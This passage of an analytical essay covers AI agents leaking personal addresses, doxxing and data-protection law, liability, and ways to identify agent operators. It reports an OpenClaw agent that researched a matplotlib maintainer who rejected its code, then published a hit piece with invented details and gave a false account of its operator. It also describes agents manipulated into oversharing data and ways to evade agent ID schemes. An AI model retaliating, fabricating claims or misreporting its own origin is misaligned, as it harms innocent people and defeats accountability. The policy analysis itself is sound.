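| California, since 2009 | Distributing or publishing someone's identifying details electronically, without consent | Intent to make the person fear for their safety, and the purpose of imminently causing others to harass or injure them |
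| Hong Kong, since 2021 | Disclosing personal data without consent | Intent to cause harm to the person or their family, or recklessness about causing it |
| Netherlands, since 2024 | Obtaining, spreading or making available someone's identifying data | The purpose of frightening the person, causing them serious nuisance or seriously hindering their work |

Suppose a stalker asks the designer's agent for her address, and the agent sends it to him in a private message. Under the Dutch law, he could be guilty as soon as he has the address, if a prosecutor can show that he wanted it in order to frighten her. The other two laws fit his case less closely, because he hasn't yet passed the address on. Laws against stalking or threats may apply to what he does next.

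If a requester persuades the agent to post its operator's address in a public channel, a prosecutor could argue that the requester published it, using the agent as a tool. Criminal law already applies similar reasoning to a person who tricks an innocent messenger into committing a crime. Courts don't appear to have decided whether it applies when the messenger is a language model that could have refused.

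If the man only wants to send a present, nobody has committed any of these offences. He has no harmful purpose, and the designer is the victim. A court can't convict the agent, since the law doesn't treat software as a person. The company that made the model didn't want her address to be disclosed.

Hong Kong's recklessness standard comes closest to covering a mistake. Roughly, a person is reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it anyway. A business might meet that description if it kept running an agent after learning that the agent gave customers' addresses to their former partners. A court would still have to find that the business legally "disclosed" what its agent wrote, and that the managers foresaw harm to the people concerned and not just embarrassment. A single unexpected answer would almost certainly not meet the standard.

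There is good reason to require intent, since without that requirement a person who forwards an invitation showing a friend's address could become a criminal. But the requirement means doxxing laws mainly deal with the person who misuses an address and do little about an agent that carelessly gives one out.

### What data protection law asks

Data protection law is better suited to mistakes because someone can break it without meaning to hurt anyone. The most influential example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It puts most duties on the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, and some on the "processor", who handles the data on the controller's behalf.

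The designer has duties to her clients, whose names, numbers and invoices are in her mailbox, but no duty to protect herself from her own agent. She needs a lawful reason to use her clients' data, must use it only as far as necessary, and must protect it with suitable security. The data is harder to protect when strangers can question an agent connected to the mailbox.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it doesn't apply when someone has an agent organise a family birthday. In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 case about the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption doesn't cover putting other people's details on a website anyone can read. An operator whose agent posts about her sister's illness on a public forum probably couldn't rely on the exemption, although no court seems to have ruled on a post that the operator neither wrote nor saw.

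If her agent reveals a client's details, the designer may have to report it. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, even by accident. European regulators already apply this definition to emails sent to the wrong person. An agent's mistaken reply looks similar, so it could also be a breach, even if nobody broke into anything.

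Companies that run agents for the public can't use the household exemption, even when their customers can. They must also design their products to protect data by default, which means the default settings must not make someone's data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless that person takes some action. An agent that posted its operator's address in an open forum without asking could violate this rule. Giving the address to one buyer is less clearly a violation, because one buyer isn't an indefinite number of people, but the more general duty to limit the use of data would still apply.

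It is unsettled whether a company that trains and runs an agent is a controller or a processor under the GDPR when the agent chooses what to tell an outsider. A processor is supposed to follow the customer's instructions, but the customer may have given only a vague instruction to sell a keyboard, while the agent chose who received the information and when. Developers of free software that people run on their own computers never receive the data, so the GDPR mostly doesn't apply to them.

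The legal duties of the person who asks depend on who they are. A private individual who wants an address for a parcel probably falls within the household exemption. If he posts the address online, he likely becomes a controller and needs a legal justification, which he almost certainly lacks. A company that collects personal data has duties from the start and may ask only for what it needs. In Liu's experiment, two extra boxes marked "recommended" on booking forms led agents to reveal far more, but a request that exceeds this limit isn't lawful just because an agent answers it.

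The United States has no general federal privacy law. Dupré notes that databases of home addresses generally don't violate federal privacy laws and operate in a legal grey area. So an American who receives the designer's address from her agent may not be breaking any privacy law by keeping it, unless a state law or a confidentiality agreement applies.

### Who pays when an agent gives out an address

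A small Canadian case gives some guidance on whether a business can blame its software. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision concerned bad advice and doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would make the designer responsible if her agent gave away a client's address.

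It helps her less when the address is her own. She would have to show that the company behind the agent or the model did something wrong, and the company could reply that she connected the mailbox, chose the settings and accepted terms that warned of mistakes. Under the GDPR she could claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that fear of future misuse can count as damage. But she would have to prove that the fear was well founded and that a breach of the regulation caused it.

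The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. If a stalker used an address from a commercial agent to find and injure the designer, she could argue that the agent was defective, and the stalker's part in the attack would not reduce the maker's liability. Courts will have to decide whether answering a stranger's question is a defect when the operator's settings allowed it. The directive doesn't compensate people for a loss of privacy alone, so it wouldn't help the designer if she moved house before anyone hurt her. It also excludes free software developed outside a business, so it wouldn't help her if her agent ran on OpenClaw.

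## When there is good reason to identify an operator

The best argument for identifying operators is a February 2026 case in which an AI agent publicly attacked a stranger, who had no way to find out whose agent it was.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes go into the code. Because AI tools had flooded them with poor contributions, matplotlib's maintainers accepted new code only if a person who understood it was involved. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, and Shambaugh rejected it under this rule.

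The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but left the post online. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post.

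### What the activity records could establish

Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's behaviour, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. Shambaugh reported on The Shamblog that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack 8 hours in. Nobody could keep that up by hand, so the activity was almost certainly automated.

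The records couldn't show who had decided on the attack, because a person could have ordered it and then left the agent to carry it out. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought an OpenClaw agent might well launch such an attack by itself but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do so.

The records did not identify the operator either. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but it was mostly replying to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when Americans were online. The agent's name and profile picture also didn't help. A commenter on his blog traced the picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1373*, still lists the deployer as unknown.

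### The operator comes forward without a name

Six days after the attack, the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, describing a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said they had given the agent very little guidance. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

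Posting on the blog proved that the writer controlled it, but outsiders can't check the writer's other claims. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved it, and 5% that a person had only pretended to be an agent. Which of these happened affects how much blame the operator deserves, but it matters less for who should have taken the post down, since in all three cases somebody controlled the account and left the attack up.

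The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep personal data from leaking, and had switched between models from several companies so that none of them saw everything. The isolation and separate accounts are much like the setup that would best protect the designer. Such a setup stops an agent from doxxing its operator, but when the operator is careless, it also stops victims from finding out who is responsible.

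Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so the public could still see what had happened. The account then went quiet. He had found clues to the operator's location and demographic group, but he kept them to himself because he didn't think a "witch hunt" would be productive.

### Who bears the cost of anonymity

Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and law all depend on being able to trace an action to a person and hold that person to account. An agent can prevent this. Someone who publishes an attack under their own name risks their reputation. Rathbun's operator was anonymous and so risked little more than a GitHub account, even though the attack had Shambaugh's full name in its title.

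He adds that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people. No single company can stop the agents, because OpenClaw runs on people's own computers.

In a second incident that week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. Ars Technica retracted the article, and its reporter apologised. Rathbun had apologised too, but in its case Shambaugh had no accountable person to take down the post.

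But this comparison supports having someone answer for an agent more than publishing that person's name. Shambaugh first wrote about the false quotations without naming the article's writers. He asked the publication for a correction, and his request was enough to start one.

There are also good reasons not to expose operators in general. Most have done nothing like this. If every agent had to display its operator's legal name, the designer would lose her privacy because of what other people's agents did, and the stranger on Discord could start looking for her address straight away.

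Exposure also invites retaliation, even against someone who was only careless. By the time Rathbun's operator came forward, the story had spread so widely that publishing a name would probably have led to threats, possibly to a home with other people in it. Angry strangers don't match their punishment to the offence, and nobody can make them stop once the victim is satisfied.

They may also go after the wrong person. In 2021, after the journalist Stanley Roberts broke the story that a San Francisco café had refused to seat on-duty police officers, blogs wrongly reported that he owned it, and he received a flood of abuse, according to SFist's *Stanley Roberts wrongly identified as owner of restaurant* (2021). MPR News' *Minnesota man misidentified in mass shooting aftermath* (2018) describes how internet users wrongly linked a man with the online ID "Ravenchamps" to a shooting. People hunting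 for an agent's operator would have similar clues, such as a username or a writing style, and the agent may have made some of them up.

These objections are a strong case against naming the operator publicly, but a much weaker one against requiring the operator to answer to the victim, a platform or a court.

### Four ways of revealing an operator

"Revealing the operator" can mean four quite different things.

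| What happens | Who learns what | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the name | Everyone learns who the operator is | None |
| The victim gets a contact channel | The victim can reach the operator but needn't learn the name | The victim has a complaint about the agent |
| A platform holds a verified identity in confidence | The platform knows the name, and others learn at most that it does | The operator proves their identity before the agent may use the platform |
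| A court orders disclosure | The victim learns the name, and the public may learn it if the case goes ahead | A judge finds the victim's claim strong enough |

A contact channel would have been enough for most of what Shambaugh wanted, which was for the operator to explain what had happened and stop the agent. He had invited the operator to write to him anonymously. To verify their claim, they would send him a unique string of characters and post the same string from one of Rathbun's accounts. An impostor couldn't post from those accounts, so Shambaugh could be fairly sure that he was dealing with someone who controlled the agent, without learning who it was.

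The channel was weak because it was voluntary. The operator let the agent run for six more days, and another operator might never have replied. A platform can apply more pressure. GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its blog. Without knowing the operator's name, it could have forwarded Shambaugh's complaint to the address on the account and suspended the agent if nobody answered within a day.

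A verified identity helps when an operator ignores complaints or keeps opening new accounts, because the platform can then ban the person. The platform also has the name on record if a court later asks for it. But someone could steal the records or trick an employee into releasing them, which would mostly harm operators who have done nothing wrong. A leaked register of legal names would do more damage than Moltbook's exposed email addresses. The risk seems reasonable for an agent that moves other people's money, but harder to justify for one that answers questions on Discord.

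For a victim who wants compensation, the main way to get an operator's name is through a court. In the United States, the victim can sue an unidentified "John Doe" and ask the court to order a platform to hand over identifying information. The test varies by state. In *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 case about anonymous messages on a finance forum, a New Jersey appeals court required the person suing to try to notify the anonymous writer, who then gets time to object. The person suing must also identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. English courts can make comparable orders, known as Norwich Pharmacal orders, against a third party involved in someone else's wrongdoing.

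Shambaugh could have found this test hard to meet. Much of the attack was speculation about his motives, and American defamation law generally protects opinions, though the invented details might have given him a claim. Even with an order, a company can only disclose information it has. GitHub may have only an email address and some IP addresses, and in that case Shambaugh would have needed a second order against an internet provider. The companies that sold the operator access to models may have had a billing name, but Shambaugh would first have had to identify those companies.

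Getting a court order takes money and months, so it is a poor way to stop an agent that is still posting. Douglas' condition that exposure go no further than necessary therefore favours trying the contact channel first, then the platform, and then a court if the harm is serious enough. Publishing the name is rarely necessary, because the other routes can get the victim what they need without also identifying the operator to people who are merely angry.

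### Identifiers for agents

Several researchers have proposed giving each agent an identifier, so that a victim or investigator can begin tracing its operator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, to link an action to the agent, its user, and the companies that developed and deployed it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed early design. It compares an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which lets a regulator look up that plane's maintenance and incident history. An AI system's ID would contain a unique string and a set of "attributes", such as the company running the system, its safety tests and any earlier incidents. Each ID would belong to one "instance", roughly a single user's chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently.

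An ID doesn't have to include the operator's name. Chan and colleagues think attaching a user identifier may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. Even then, perhaps only government authorities should see the user's identity. They warn that whoever receives the identity could pass it on, deliberately or not. Their design therefore fits the confidential arrangement in the table much better than it fits publication.

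An ID is also useful only if others can trust it. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge a new one in a company's name, or attach a real ID to a different agent. The last is the most worrying for operators, because if someone copied the ID of the designer's agent and used it for an attack like Rathbun's, investigators would come to her. Chan and colleagues suggest digital signatures to guard against forgery. To guard against copying, they suggest existing methods that bind a claim to a particular piece of content.

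*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID could let someone act against the particular agent causing harm, much as an operating system can restrict a single program. It also acknowledges that IDs could help attackers target an agent's users. A permanent public ID carries this risk even if it doesn't include the operator's name, because anyone can use it to collect everything the agent has posted and look for clues to who the operator is. Giving an agent a different public ID on each platform would make this harder, but someone would still need to be able to connect the IDs when there was a good reason.

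Newer proposals tie the agent more tightly to a person. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that combines a biometric check of the operator, an identity record on a blockchain, and cryptographic proof of which program ran. This would make it harder to swap in different code or run someone else's agent. It wouldn't have shown what Rathbun's operator intended, because an agent can write an attack without anyone changing its program.

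*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns a national identity system for agents in China, comes closest to a compromise between the two sides. Agents would be anonymous in public, but each would be linked to a verified person whom the authorities could lawfully trace. The main way around this, which the paper acknowledges, is to pay, pressure or impersonate another person to pass the identity check, so that tracing leads to that "straw" person. Because the check happens once per person, not once per agent, one straw can register any number of agents. Someone whose identity was stolen could then face an official-looking accusation, which is harder to dispel than a rumour.

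*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "traceable identity" among its principles for agents. It calls for credentials that expire, cover only a defined set of actions, and can't pass from one agent to another. Whoever deploys an agent should renew its credentials when the underlying model changes. Under that rule, Rathbun's operator, who changed models regularly, apparently to be harder to follow, would have had to renew the credentials each time.

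Official standards are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agent identity, in February 2026. That spring, NIST was still collecting comments on how existing methods for identifying and authorising software could apply to agents. Its standards are generally voluntary, so a finished one would bind an operator only if a law, contract or platform required it.

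Under all of these proposals, a company that runs agents for its customers can attach an ID to each one, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home can leave it out. Platforms could refuse agents without IDs, but an operator could then register the agent as a human. Chan and colleagues recommend only "limited experimentation" for now, mainly where AI systems make payments or contact people. They suggest that services admit systems without IDs but slow them down. Under that rule, Rathbun could still have published its attack without an ID, because publishing a single blog post doesn't require speed.

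### Why the agent is the wrong one to ask

Suppose the designer's agent posts something false about a man called Tom, and he asks it on Discord who runs it. He has a good reason to ask and may have a right to an answer from somebody, but the agent is a bad source for that answer.

The agent can't check that he is Tom. The false post is public, so anyone who has read it can claim to be its victim, including a stalker looking for the designer. An impostor fooled Ash about its own operator, and an agent knows even less about an outsider. An agent that gave victims its operator's name would therefore also give it to anyone who convincingly claimed to be a victim.

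Even if Tom could prove who he was, the agent would have to decide whether his complaint justified exposing its operator. A judge making that decision hears evidence, at least in principle from both sides. The agent has only Tom's account and its own, and it may be wrong about what it did.

The agent's answer may also be false. In a comment about who was responsible for the attack, Rathbun wrote that it had been "deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was its own account name. That answer was useless but harmless, but a false answer that named a real person would be more dangerous. A malicious operator could enter the name of someone they dislike in the agent's profile file and wait for a victim to ask. The agent's answer is least reliable when its operator has planned the harm, which is also when the victim most needs to know who the operator is.

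The designer would also get no warning. Under the *Dendrite* test, a person suing an anonymous writer must try to notify the writer before a court unmasks them, so that the writer can object, perhaps because the person suing is a violent former partner. If the agent answers Tom, the designer finds out only after he has her name, when she can't appeal the decision or undo it.

The agent can still help him without identifying her. It can stop posting about him, keep its logs, tell him how to report it to Discord, and pass his complaint on to her. If the agent represents a business, it should also name the business. Customers need to know which company they are dealing with, and the GDPR requires a company to identify itself when it collects people's data from them. The agent can name the business without giving out the home address of the person who set it up.

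Passing on a complaint works only if the operator reads it, and Rathbun's operator had told the agent to handle such things alone. So a victim also needs a way to reach the operator without going through the agent. The operator can put a separate contact address on the agent's public profile, which takes a few minutes and reveals nothing else about her. If she doesn't, the platform has to forward the complaint and be willing to suspend the agent.
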